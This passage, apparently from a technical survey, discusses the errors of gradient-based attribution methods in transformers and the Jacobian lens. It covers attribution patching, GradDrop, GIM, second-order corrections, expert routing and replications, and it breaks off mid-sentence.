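Cancellation is the other cause they found. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the gradient adds these effects together. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the gradient then overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

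GradDrop addresses this by making one estimate per layer, each with the gradient blocked through whatever that layer adds to the residual stream, and averaging the absolute values. If the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one layer of a 36-layer model, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, while blocking most of the others gives 0.01. The average is about 0.04, which is below the true effect but four times the original estimate. GradDrop needs about one backward pass per layer.

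To check that cancellation was responsible, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. Two of the three neurons whose ranks GradDrop corrected most had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, a clear sign of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

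The full method, AtP*, combines both fixes. It outperformed plain attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, although many of the tests used a single pair of prompts. Cancellation depends on the prompts, and GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many pairs. The softmax fix is therefore more worthwhile than GradDrop for most analyses.

### Attention weights that compensate for one another

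*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) studies positions with similar values. Suppose the attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Suppressing either of the first two scores alone moves its weight to the other position, which leaves the output at 1. Suppressing both moves the weight to the third position and lowers the output to 0.

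Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They prove that the gradient for each such score is close to zero, even when the gradient for its weight is large. In the example, the score's gradient is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. This differs from saturation because the gradient correctly predicts the effect of changing one score. Activation patching of a single score would also show no effect. Neither method measures what the two positions do together.

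The paper's method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), is designed to estimate the joint effect. During the backward pass only, it recomputes the softmax with the scores divided by 2 (a temperature of 2). For example, weights of 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001 become 0.489, 0.489 and 0.022. With the same three values as before, pⱼ(vⱼ − o) for the first score rises from 0.0005 to 0.011. GIM also freezes the normalisation scale and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two functions of the same input.

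The researchers found self-repair in every input, between 65 and 1,200 times on average depending on the model and dataset, although these counts depend on thresholds chosen for illustration. They evaluated GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which keeps the highest-ranked parts of a model, patches the rest, and measures how much of the original behaviour remains. GIM averaged 2.13 on the benchmark's main metric, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching and 1.56 for the better of two versions of integrated gradients. On a second metric, GIM scored about the same as integrated gradients.

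The temperature has no exact derivation. Edin and colleagues chose it by trial on two datasets. They acknowledge that GIM assumes a change always affects all the compensating scores together, which may not be true. GIM is therefore a poor choice for estimating the effect of changing one component.

### Correcting the curvature of the whole network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested GIM on exactly that question. It was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Their own correction adds a second-order term to the gradient estimate:

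estimated effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, δ is the change in the activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The correction needs only the product Hδ, which takes one extra backward pass. For large changes, the method splits δ into equal steps and recomputes g and Hδ at the start of each one.

The table gives the error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, which was used to test RelP, the model has to work out who receives an object.

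| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 71.4 |

The five-step correction works well for names in two of the models but barely helps with facts, where the researchers replaced a word with a random token. In Pythia-410M, a single step made the estimate much worse. GIM's errors are partly due to scale, because GIM halves many gradients and this test measures absolute size. But scale can't be the only reason, because on the one task where GIM reduced the error, it identified the important heads less well.

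A single step can be inadequate when the softmax is saturated. In the softmax example, the second derivative is as small as the first, so the second-order correction only moves the predicted weight from 0.996 to 0.980. Five steps give 0.049, much closer to the true weight of 0.119.

Zhang and Wang argue that fixes aimed at the patched component are incomplete because most of the error comes from the layers after it. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They count AtP* as one of these local fixes but exclude it from their comparison because it works on smaller units. Their results are therefore not evidence against recomputing the softmax for queries and keys, where the nonlinearity comes immediately after the patch.

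### Gated MLPs

A gated MLP computes

W_down (φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where φ is a smooth activation function such as SiLU or GELU. Each hidden coordinate is the product of two functions of the same input. Suppose that for some input the factors are 10 and 3, and that both grow in proportion to the input. The output is 30. By the product rule, gradient times input gives 10 × 3 from the first factor and 10 × 3 from the second, a total of 60.

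As with x² in the first section, the derivative predicts small changes correctly, but the total is twice the output. Attention scores have the same problem, because a query and a key can both depend on the same hidden state. In an example from Edin and colleagues, the product of a query and a key is 180, but the gradient estimate of the effect of removing their common input is 360.

Golden corrects the total by freezing the activated gate and differentiating only the other factor, while GIM and RelP halve the gradient. Both approaches give 30 here, but they can divide it differently between earlier components. If the factor 10 came entirely from one component and the factor 3 entirely from another, halving would assign 15 to each. Freezing the gate would assign 0 to the component that set it and 30 to the other, although removing either would reduce the output to zero.

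Halving seems fairer in this case, and Edin and colleagues cite a justification for it based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. They also call halving an oversimplification. A component may affect one factor much more than the other, and an equal split can't reflect that.

The activation function causes a smaller error. ReLU has a constant slope on each side of zero, so gradient times input equals the output, as in the bias-free ReLU networks of the previous section. The slope of SiLU, which is z · sigmoid(z), varies with z, so this equality does not hold in general.

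| Input z | ReLU output | ReLU gradient times input | SiLU output | SiLU gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 | 0.18 |

For large positive inputs, SiLU behaves like ReLU, but for an input of −2 its attribution has the wrong sign. The same is true of GELU, which multiplies z by the normal cumulative probability instead of the sigmoid. Freezing the sigmoid or the probability makes the attribution equal the output again. ReLU's derivative can still be misleading when a patch crosses zero. At −0.5 the derivative is zero, but adding 2 to the input produces an output of 1.5.

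Kramár and colleagues avoided part of this problem by patching each neuron's value after the activation function, because the rest of the computation is more nearly linear in that value. Zhang and Wang's results support this choice. Their second-order correction reduced the error by 56 to 67 per cent for values taken before the activation function, but by only 2 to 7 per cent for values taken after it.

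### Soft-capping and the linear parts

Some models, including Gemma 2, limit logits with soft-capping, which replaces a value z with c · tanh(z/c). The result is close to z when z is small and never exceeds the cap c. Its derivative is 1 − tanh²(z/c), which falls towards zero as the capped value approaches c. With a cap of 30, a logit of 30 becomes 22.8, but gradient times input gives 12.6. For a logit of 60, the figures are 28.9 and 4.2.

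This problem is easy to avoid for the final logits. Soft-capping never changes the order of the tokens, so an analyst who wants to know why the model ranked "Paris" above "Rome" can explain the difference between their uncapped logits. Gemma 2 also caps its attention scores, so saturation can occur at the cap as well as in the softmax. Recomputing the attention weights accounts for both, provided the calculation includes the cap. None of the comparisons in this section measures the effect of soft-capping separately.

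Several parts of a transformer need no correction. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values, the output matrix of an attention head and the unembedding are linear, apart from any biases, so each is its own Jacobian and gives the exact change in output for an input change of any size. The Jacobian of the residual addition is the identity. Rotary position encoding rotates each query and key through angles that depend only on the token's position, so it is also linear and preserves length.

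### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with many, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and selects the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs with weights based on the scores. The weights have ordinary derivatives, but the selection stays constant under small changes to the input and then switches abruptly.

Suppose a router picks the higher-scoring of two experts and gives it a weight of 1. The experts have scores of 1.0 and 0.9 and outputs of 5 and −3. The derivative of the output with respect to either score is zero, but lowering the first score by 0.2 changes the output from 5 to −3. Averaging gradients along the path from 1.0 to 0.8 also gives zero, because the gradient is zero on both sides of the switch.

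Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, tested how well gradients estimate the effect of replacing experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses 8 of 256 experts per layer, and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which uses 8 of 128. On multiple-choice questions, they replaced active experts with inactive ones in up to three layers and compared the actual change in the logit difference between two answers with gradient-based estimates.

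The main test of the cause was to rerun the models with all later expert choices fixed. The average error of the five-step second-order estimate fell from 0.0553 to 0.0002 logits in Qwen and from 0.1215 to 0.0014 in Gemma. The interventions still had over 90 per cent of their usual average effect, so the improvement did not come from having little left to predict. By contrast, increasing the number of steps from five to twenty on a subset of the interventions left the error at 0.0569 in Qwen and reduced it only from 0.1152 to 0.1134 in Gemma.

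Nearly all the error that remained after the smooth corrections came from switches between experts. The evidence is unusually clear because the rest of each model could change in response during the runs. The experiment covers only expert replacements at the last token of the prompt, so the proportion could differ for changes elsewhere in the model.

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) found a related problem in the smaller mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, using 120 factual questions. Integrated-gradients attributions should add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. They were far from this total when the router reselected experts at each step of the path, and much closer when Nguyen fixed the selection.

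Fixing the experts is suitable for describing a past computation, but it leaves out part of an intervention's effect. Xu and colleagues therefore developed a predictor that estimates the effect of later expert switches from the recorded router scores and expert outputs. It reduced the error of the five-step estimate by 60 to 63 per cent in Qwen and by 22 to 47 per cent in Gemma. In Qwen, it also found 79 per cent of the five most influential expert combinations, compared with 63 per cent for the five-step estimate. The predictor currently takes more computation than running the interventions directly, so there is no reason to use it for a short list of candidates.

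### Which component does the most harm

Edin and colleagues provide the best comparison for models without expert routing. They removed each of GIM's modifications in turn and scored the resulting input-token attributions for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the highest-scoring tokens are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain. The table shows their results averaged over five models and six datasets.

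| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without freezing the normalisation scale | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Plain gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.60 |

Correcting the double counting at products helped most, followed by freezing the normalisation scale, while modifying the softmax made little difference. Without halving gradients at products, GIM was no better on average than plain gradient times input, even though it still froze the normalisation scale. Ali and colleagues found that freezing the scale alone helped a lot, but they tested older models without gated MLPs.

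A likely explanation is that double counting compounds once the normalisation scale is frozen. Freezing restores the attribution that the exact normalisation derivative removes, and each product then doubles it. A path through ten products can get about 1,000 times its proper weight relative to the direct path along the residual stream. Anyone who freezes normalisation in a gated model should therefore also correct the products.

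These results don't show how much of the harm comes from the MLPs, because GIM also halves gradients at two products inside attention. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that MLPs matter more than attention. Its method learns to rank components by training on the effects of patching. As of September 2026, it led the official leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Gradient methods that performed poorly disagreed with its ranking of MLP blocks but not with its ranking of attention heads.

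In mixture-of-experts models, routing is probably the component to handle first. Second-order terms removed only 7 per cent of the first-order error in Qwen and 23 per cent in Gemma on one of the three question sets, whereas holding the experts fixed removed almost all the remaining error. However, no study has compared routing with the other components on a single measure.

Softmax ranks low in these averages because the scores are for input tokens, which can also affect the output through the value vectors. Queries and keys affect the output only through the attention weights, so recomputing the softmax is still worthwhile when studying why a head attends where it does.

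## Averaging Jacobians over many texts

A Jacobian computed on one text depends on the attention weights, gates and experts the model used for that text, so it may show little about what a hidden state does in general. Averaging over many texts removes some of this dependence, but the average may not describe the model's behaviour on any particular text. The main example is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

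### The formula

For each layer ℓ, the lens has one matrix:

J̄ = E[ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t) ]

The average E runs over texts, source positions t, and target positions t′ that are the same as t or later. To read a hidden state h, the analyst computes

lens(h) = softmax(U · Norm(J̄ h))

and lists the tokens with the highest probabilities. The matrix takes the place of all the layers between ℓ and the output.

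The paper averages Jacobians over many texts because the Jacobian for one text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with its use of the concept in that text. For example, in a text that asks for opposites, strengthening "hot" might raise the score of "cold". Over many texts, such effects should largely cancel, leaving the tendency to say "hot".

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) write lenses in the general form softmax(U · Norm(Lh + b)). The logit lens sets L to the identity matrix and b to zero. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) learns L and b for each layer by training its output to match the model's final output. The Jacobian lens sets L to J̄ and b to zero.

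The lens sets b to zero, so J̄h is not a prediction of the final hidden state. A first-order approximation around a typical state μ would be f(μ) + J(h − μ). The lens instead multiplies all of h by J̄ and drops the constant term, as gradient times input does.

The lens vector for a token is J̄ᵀu, where u is the token's unembedding vector. Murphy and Brostow first fold the gain of the final normalisation layer into u. Because averaging is linear, the lens vector is exactly the gradient of the score u · h_final averaged over all the contexts. This score leaves out the division by the final normalisation scale. A small step along the lens vector may still lower the score in some texts.

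### Computing the average

The published algorithm computes the matrices for all layers together:

1. Run the model on a text and store the hidden states at every layer and position.
2. Pick one coordinate of the final hidden state, set its gradient to 1 at every position, and run a backward pass. At each earlier layer and position t, this gives the derivative of the coordinate's sum over all positions. Only positions from t onwards contribute, because attention never looks ahead.
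3. Average these derivatives over t to get one row of each layer's matrix for this text.
4. Repeat for every coordinate, then average the matrices over all texts.

Computing the average Jacobian for a model with 4,096 hidden-state coordinates takes 4,096 backward passes per text, or about 4.1 million for 1,000 texts, although software can run many in a batch. After that, reading a hidden state takes one matrix multiplication.

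Step 2 sums over target positions, whereas the formula averages over them. Summing gives every pair of positions equal weight, and the difference in size disappears when the lens normalises J̄h. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs. The first token is the source in 128 of them and the last token in only one. The first 16 positions make up an eighth of the text but are the source in 23 per cent of the pairs, so anything unusual about early positions strongly affects the average.

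### The design choices

The researchers tested several versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored each version on how well it found concepts the model was known to be using and on how much the output changed when they removed a concept's lens vector.

| Choice | Default | Alternatives | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target layer | Next to last | Last | Including the last block can add noise to the readings |
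| Attention weights | Differentiated | Frozen | Freezing can increase the effect of removing a vector |
| Target positions | Current and later | Current only, or later only | Main findings hold |
| Combining the matrices | Mean | Median of each entry | Mean slightly better at finding concepts when the target is the next-to-last layer |
| Outliers | Included | Exclude very long hidden states, or texts with very large Jacobians | Similar across the versions tested |
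| First few tokens | Included | Excluded | No meaningful improvement |
| Data | 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, similar to pretraining data | 1 to 1,000 sequences | Better than the other lenses from about 10, with modest gains after that |

The frozen version blocks gradients through queries and keys, but none of these versions freezes the normalisation scale. An outside reviewer whom Anthropic asked for a public assessment pointed out that versions limited to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured advantage seems to come from including later positions.

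### Comparison with the logit and tuned lenses

The main comparison used six sets of prompts. Answering each prompt required an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one example, the answer was "red" and the intermediate concept was "Mars". The researchers recorded the best rank each lens gave the concept across all layers at a chosen position.

| Test | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
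|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the intermediate concept | Best on all six sets | Close on two, well behind on four | Behind both, with almost nothing on two |
| Effect of removing the concept's vector, on multi-step questions | About twice that of the others | Smaller | Smaller |
| Changing the answer by swapping two concepts' vectors | Succeeds most often | Less often | Less often |
| Matching the model's next-token prediction | Worst through most of the network | In between | Best at every layer |

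The paper treats the last result as an advantage, because a lens that predicts the output well can hide the steps before it. On the "Mars" question, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's matrix L was effectively the identity, and removing the constant b made its output almost the same as the logit lens's. Its better predictions there came from a constant that does not depend on the hidden state, so a lens can predict the next token accurately even when it extracts nothing from the state.

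This defence is convincing, but it means the case for the Jacobian lens depends on the other tests. The concept-finding test partly favours the Jacobian lens. In the two sets where the tuned lens found almost nothing, the chosen position came just before a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token had little chance of naming the concept. The removal and swapping tests are stronger evidence because they measure whether the model uses the directions.

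The tuned lens also agrees with the other two in the last few layers. In the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens gives noisy readings, and its vectors are nearly perpendicular to those of the other two lenses and lie in a low-rank subspace. The paper leaves open whether early layers contain little that the model could put into words or the averaged Jacobian fails to capture it.

### What averaging does to the normalisation Jacobian

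The single-input Jacobian of RMSNorm deletes the radial direction completely, but averaging spreads this deletion over many directions. To derive the effect, set the gain to one, ε to zero, and suppose that all hidden states have the same length. The average is then

E[J_Norm] = (1/r)(I − C), where C = E[x̂x̂ᵀ]

For any unit vector v, the averaged Jacobian deletes a fraction vᵀCv of the component along v. This fraction is the average squared cosine between v and the hidden states. The fractions add up to one over a full set of perpendicular directions, so the total deleted is still equivalent to one whole direction.

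If the hidden states are spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the averaged Jacobian deletes 1/4,096 of any direction (0.02 per cent). If they instead all have a cosine of 0.9 with a shared direction m and are otherwise spread evenly, it deletes 81 per cent of m. The remaining 19 per cent of the deletion is divided among the other 4,095 directions, at about 0.005 per cent each.

Divided by its length, one of the hidden states is 0.90m + 0.44p, where the unit vector p is the direction that distinguishes it from the others. The state's own Jacobian sends it to zero, but the average Jacobian turns it into 0.17m + 0.44p, apart from the factor 1/r. This lowers its cosine with m from 0.9 to 0.37. Averaging therefore has much the same effect as subtracting most of the shared component, and this may be one reason why the lens gives specific words.

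The derivation covers only one normalisation layer. In the full lens, the residual path carries m forward unchanged, and the average of a product of Jacobians generally differs from the product of their averages. Hidden states also vary in length, and each enters the average with a weight of 1/r, so longer states count for less.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

An attention sink is a position, typically the first token, that receives a large share of a head's attention even though its content matters little for the prediction. Softmax weights must add up to one, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no position is relevant. Massive activations often occur at the same positions, possibly because they shrink the large gradients that sinks receive in training, as *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* argues.

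In the earlier example, a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates of size 0.5, and one of them grows to 500, raising the normalisation scale from 0.5 to 7.8. After RMSNorm, the large coordinate is 63.9, just below the maximum possible value of 64, and the others have shrunk from 1 to 0.064. Two such states with unrelated small coordinates have a cosine of 0.996, so later components receive almost the same vector whatever the text at that position. An attention head can easily learn a query that matches this nearly constant vector.

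The massive activation also changes the derivative. The factor 1/r falls from 2 to 0.13, and the projection removes 99.6 per cent of any change to the large coordinate. If one position in 128 has this activation and the rest are ordinary, the average slope for this coordinate is still about 1.98.

Multiplying the massive activation by this slope gives about 990, but the true normalised value is 64. The average fits ordinary positions but extrapolates badly to the sink. An analyst should therefore measure the lengths of hidden states before using the lens, and distrust its readings where those lengths are extreme.

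Early positions can also distort the average for all other positions. The first token is the source in more pairs than any other, and many later positions attend to it. The larger normalisation scale at a sink counteracts this, but only in layers where the massive activation is already present. The overall effect has to be measured for each model.

### One failed and two successful replications

Early positions mattered a great deal on GPT-2. A self-described beginner in the field fitted the lens to GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, then compared it with the logit lens by how highly each ranked the model's top prediction on 60 test prompts. The fitted lens did worse at every layer of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one.

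In the early layers of the small model, the median rank averaged 8,320. Fitting without the first 16 positions reduced it to 1,937, and fitting without the first 32 reduced it to 408. The logit lens had a median rank between 1 and 43.

The ranks alone don't contradict the original paper, where the Jacobian lens was also worst at predicting the next token. The experimenter also measured the probability that each lens gave to tokens one to five positions ahead. This test is harder to dismiss, because the Jacobian lens should benefit from including later positions. In the small model, the Jacobian lens was behind by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, a factor of several thousand in probability.

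The first fit used only 30 sequences, but refitting with 150 changed little. In two checks, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly when J̄ was the identity, and its derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the actual network. But the experiment did not include the tests of intermediate concepts or interventions that the original claims mainly rest on.

The same experimenter tried keeping only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in J̄, which came from two of GPT-2's known outlier coordinates. This version appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine tokens came top across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the right prediction, so a lens can get good ranks by placing them at the top every time. Analysts should therefore check which tokens come top, as well as the scores.

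The outside reviewer and two collaborators reproduced several of the original experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 texts of 128 tokens. They excluded the first four tokens of each text because the hidden states there had unusually large norms. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, fitted a lens to the same model using 1,000 texts and excluded the first 16 positions. On a question about the largest land animal, related but unspoken concepts appeared in layers 24 to 48 and were absent below layer 20, consistent with the band of middle layers in the original study.

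The successful replications are better evidence about large models than the GPT-2 result, because they cover the kinds of test that the original claims rest on. The GPT-2 models also differ in size and design, so the failure has several possible causes. Both Qwen fits left out early positions, so they can't be used to tell whether the lens would have worked with those positions included. Excluding them has little downside and reduced the error twentyfold on GPT-2, so it is a sensible default for a new model.

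### Avoiding downstream processing

The reviewer explains why the lens works by contrasting a derivative with a regression. Suppose a hidden state represents "Michael Jordan". A regression learns which final states tend to follow it, including ideas that later layers look up, such as "basketball". The Jacobian gives the effect of an infinitesimal change to the hidden state. In the reviewer's view, this change is too small to start further processing, so the output reflects only what the hidden state already contains.

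This fits the finding that the tuned lens tends to skip to the answer, but the argument is too strong as stated. An infinitesimal change can't switch on an inactive mechanism, but it still passes through every later attention head and MLP, and can change the output of any that are already active. If a fact-retrieving MLP is active in some text, slightly strengthening "Michael Jordan" can raise "basketball" there. The argument therefore depends on averaging to remove these effects, which works only if they differ enough between texts to cancel.

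### The least-squares account

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, argue that the average Jacobian approximates a regression after all. Let f be the function from a hidden state h to the average of the final hidden states at the current and later positions. The best linear predictor of f(h), in the sense of least squares, has the slope

W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

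Stein's lemma says that if h has a Gaussian distribution, this slope equals the average Jacobian. The proof integrates by parts. For any smooth density p that falls off fast enough,

E[J_f(h)] = −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ], where s(h) = ∇ log p(h)

For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, s(h) is −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), and substituting this gives W*.

For f(x) = x³ and a standard normal x, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. If x is instead always close to 1 or −1, with equal probability, the average derivative is still about 3 but the slope is about 1. Yan and colleagues derive the exact gap for non-Gaussian inputs, and their measurements on Qwen3-8B suggest that the errors shrink towards the output. They offer the larger errors in early layers as a reason for the noisy readings there.

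Their formula for the total error is doubtful because it adds the predictor's squared error to the squared difference between the two slopes, and these have different units. The formula should weight the squared difference by the covariance of h before adding it.

A more basic problem is that the proof treats the output as a function of one hidden state, while a real output also depends on states at other positions, which are correlated with that hidden state. Suppose the output is h + c, where h is the hidden state, c comes from another position, both are standard normal, and their correlation is 0.8. Even though both variables are Gaussian, the derivative with respect to h is 1 while the least-squares slope is 1.8, because a higher h usually comes with a higher c.

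In its simplest form, the reviewer's distinction is that a Jacobian holds the other positions fixed, whereas a regression includes whatever tends to occur with h. Comparing the Jacobian lens with the tuned lens doesn't show which account is more accurate, because the tuned lens is trained on next-token probabilities. A better test would compute W* from the same texts and compare its readings with those of the Jacobian lens.

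Yan and colleagues also measured which pairs of positions contribute most to the average, and found that a small fraction account for most of its total squared size. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or to one nearby. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or receive influence from many earlier ones. In the test below, they used 200 texts to rebuild the lens from selected pairs, then counted the places in each prompt where a required concept was among the top ten tokens.

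| Pairs included | Average number of places |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Largest 20 per cent | 22.1 |
| Largest 10 per cent | 22.0 |
| Largest 1 per cent | 16.5 |
| All except a position with itself | 15.0 |
| Only a position with itself | 17.1 |

Keeping the largest 10 or 20 per cent raised the count on average, but slightly reduced it for multi-step questions. The test used only one model. A higher count also isn't necessarily better, because a lens that repeats the right concept in irrelevant places scores higher too.

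### A preference for large, coherent effects

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the least-squares account because hidden states have outlier coordinates and massive activations, and so are far from Gaussian. They also object that an average of several matrices need not resemble any of them. For example, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) each let one direction through, but their average, diag(0.5, 0.5), lets both through equally.

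The researchers computed 768 exact Jacobians for each of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, from the middle block to the last, one token ahead, on texts that ranged from recipes to Python code. The largest singular values of the average formed a different pattern from those of the individual Jacobians. The effective rank of an averaged Jacobian is therefore a poor estimate of the effective rank on a typical text.

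Their own account replaces the Gaussian assumption with an identity. For a unit direction v,

‖J̄v‖ = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Magnitude is the average length of the change that v causes in the final hidden states. Lag coherence measures how consistently these changes point the same way across later positions, and context coherence measures the same thing across texts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one direction causes a change of length 10 in every text, but the change points the opposite way in half of them. Another direction always causes the same change of length 2. In the average Jacobian, the first direction has a strength of 0 because its changes cancel, and the second has a strength of 2.

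The identity holds because each factor's denominator cancels the previous factor's numerator. It explains what the average selects without assuming anything about the distribution of hidden states. It also explains how the J-space, the set of states built from a few lens vectors, can hold little of the variance and still affect the output strongly. None of the three factors measures how much the hidden states vary along a direction.

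Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences that depended on three hidden variables, to test whether the factors predict what the lens finds. In one experiment, the variables persisted from step to step with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and the lens ranked them in order of persistence, as predicted. In another, the variables moved around a ring at different speeds, and the lens ranked the slower ones higher in every training run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. Results were noisier when the meaning of a variable depended on the context.

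These tests support the theory in models where the researchers could control the variables, but they don't show that the concepts found in Claude are there because of their coherence. The theory also averages only over later positions, leaving out a position's effect on itself, but removing that effect reduced the count from 18.7 to 15.0 in the experiment by Yan and colleagues.

The coherence identity is the most reliable of these accounts of what an average Jacobian measures. The least-squares account adds an interpretation, but that interpretation depends on assumptions that real hidden states violate. The reviewer's argument explains why holding the context fixed might help, but not which effects remain after averaging.

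### Where the average cancels

Looped transformers are a useful test because they apply the same layers repeatedly. Wang and Reid treated each application as a separate layer and fitted Jacobian lenses to two such models. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times and is trained so that the hidden state at the end of each loop can be read directly as output. Huginn-0125 repeats a four-layer core, 16 times in these experiments, and feeds the encoded input back in each time.

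A lens from early loops to the final output failed in both models. In Ouro, it returned mostly punctuation for the first three loops, although lenses aimed at the end of each loop returned meaningful concepts from the second loop onwards. In Huginn, a lens worked only within about two repetitions of its target, which appears to be partly due to the model itself. When the researchers replaced the encoded input midway, the old answer faded within about two repetitions, and the final output switched to the new answer in all 30 tests.

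Part of the explanation is that effects in different texts cancel when averaged. Wang and Reid measured the size of the average Jacobian in Ouro, on a scale where the identity matrix has size 1. It was above 1 close to the target but between 0.13 and 0.3 more than one loop away, because the same change had different effects in different texts. This is the loss of context coherence that Ostrow and colleagues describe, measured in a working language model.

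An average Jacobian can preserve a specific concept even when its outputs have low overall similarity to the true target states. The researchers used a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot" and tracked the unspoken word "Italy". Across 39 layers of the ordinary transformer Qwen3.6-27B, the average Jacobian's outputs had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 with the true target states, but "Italy" was still recoverable. Across a loop boundary in Ouro, the cosine similarity was higher, between 0.31 and 0.45, but "Italy" could not be recovered. Although this is only one riddle, it shows that overall similarity is not a reliable test of whether a lens works.

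The chain rule holds for a single text, but multiplying the average Jacobians of two stretches of layers can give a different result from averaging the Jacobian across both stretches. If two factors are both 1 in half of the texts and both −1 in the other half, their product is always 1, but the product of their averages is 0. Wang and Reid compared the product of two averages with the average computed directly and found a cosine of 0.94 to 1.00 in Ouro, 0.69 to 0.95 in Qwen and 0.25 to 0.84 in Huginn. Multiplying averages is a reasonable shortcut in Ouro, but in the other two models an analyst should compute the long-range average directly.

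## Checking how far a linear approximation holds

An exact Jacobian is reliable for small enough changes to the hidden state, but it does not show how small they have to be. To find out, an analyst has to change the state, run the rest of the model and compare the result with the Jacobian's prediction. The test below has five steps: check the derivative, enlarge the change, vary its direction, hold the length of the state constant, and compare the Jacobian's ranking of components with the ranking from activation patching.

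Here h is the hidden state, δ is the change to it, and f is the computation from h to a chosen output. The difference between two logits is a good output to choose. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, most effects of patching are linear and additive in logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their logits are equal. Raising one logit by 4 takes that token's probability from 0.5 to 0.98, but the linear approximation gives 1.5. This error comes entirely from the final softmax and would hide how linear the rest of the model is.

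### Checking the derivative

A bug can look like a failure of linearity, so the first step is to compare the Jacobian with finite differences. For a direction v of length 1 and a small step ε, Jv should be close to

(f(h + εv) − f(h − εv)) / (2ε)

If f is smooth, the gap between the central-difference estimate and the true slope shrinks in proportion to ε² until rounding error, which grows in proportion to 1/ε, becomes larger. Single-precision numbers near 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart. If an output is near 1,000 and has a slope of 1, stepping 0.001 in each direction gives two outputs that differ by 0.002, so rounding can distort the estimated slope by 3 per cent. With a step of 0.00001, the difference is smaller than the spacing and the estimate is useless. In double precision the spacing is about 10⁻¹³, and both steps work.

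*JLence*, one developer's reimplementation of the Jacobian lens, ran this check in single precision on four models and reported errors of 0.5 to 2.1 per cent. On the largest, Gemma-2-9b, the error rose from 0.5 per cent with a step of 0.1 to 7 per cent with 0.01 and 33 per cent with 0.001. This growth suggests rounding, because the error from a wrong derivative would level off as the step shrank.

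Testing only random directions can miss an accidentally frozen normalisation scale, which shows up only along the hidden state h, so the check should include the direction of h itself. It also helps to test cases with a known answer. For example, *JLence* confirmed that the Jacobian from the last layer to itself, averaged over all S(S + 1)/2 pairs of positions in a text of S tokens, is the identity times 2/(S + 1), because only S of those pairs link a position to itself.

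### Enlarging the change

The second step repeats the comparison with larger and larger changes, from about 0.1 per cent of the hidden state's length to 100 per cent. A useful measure is

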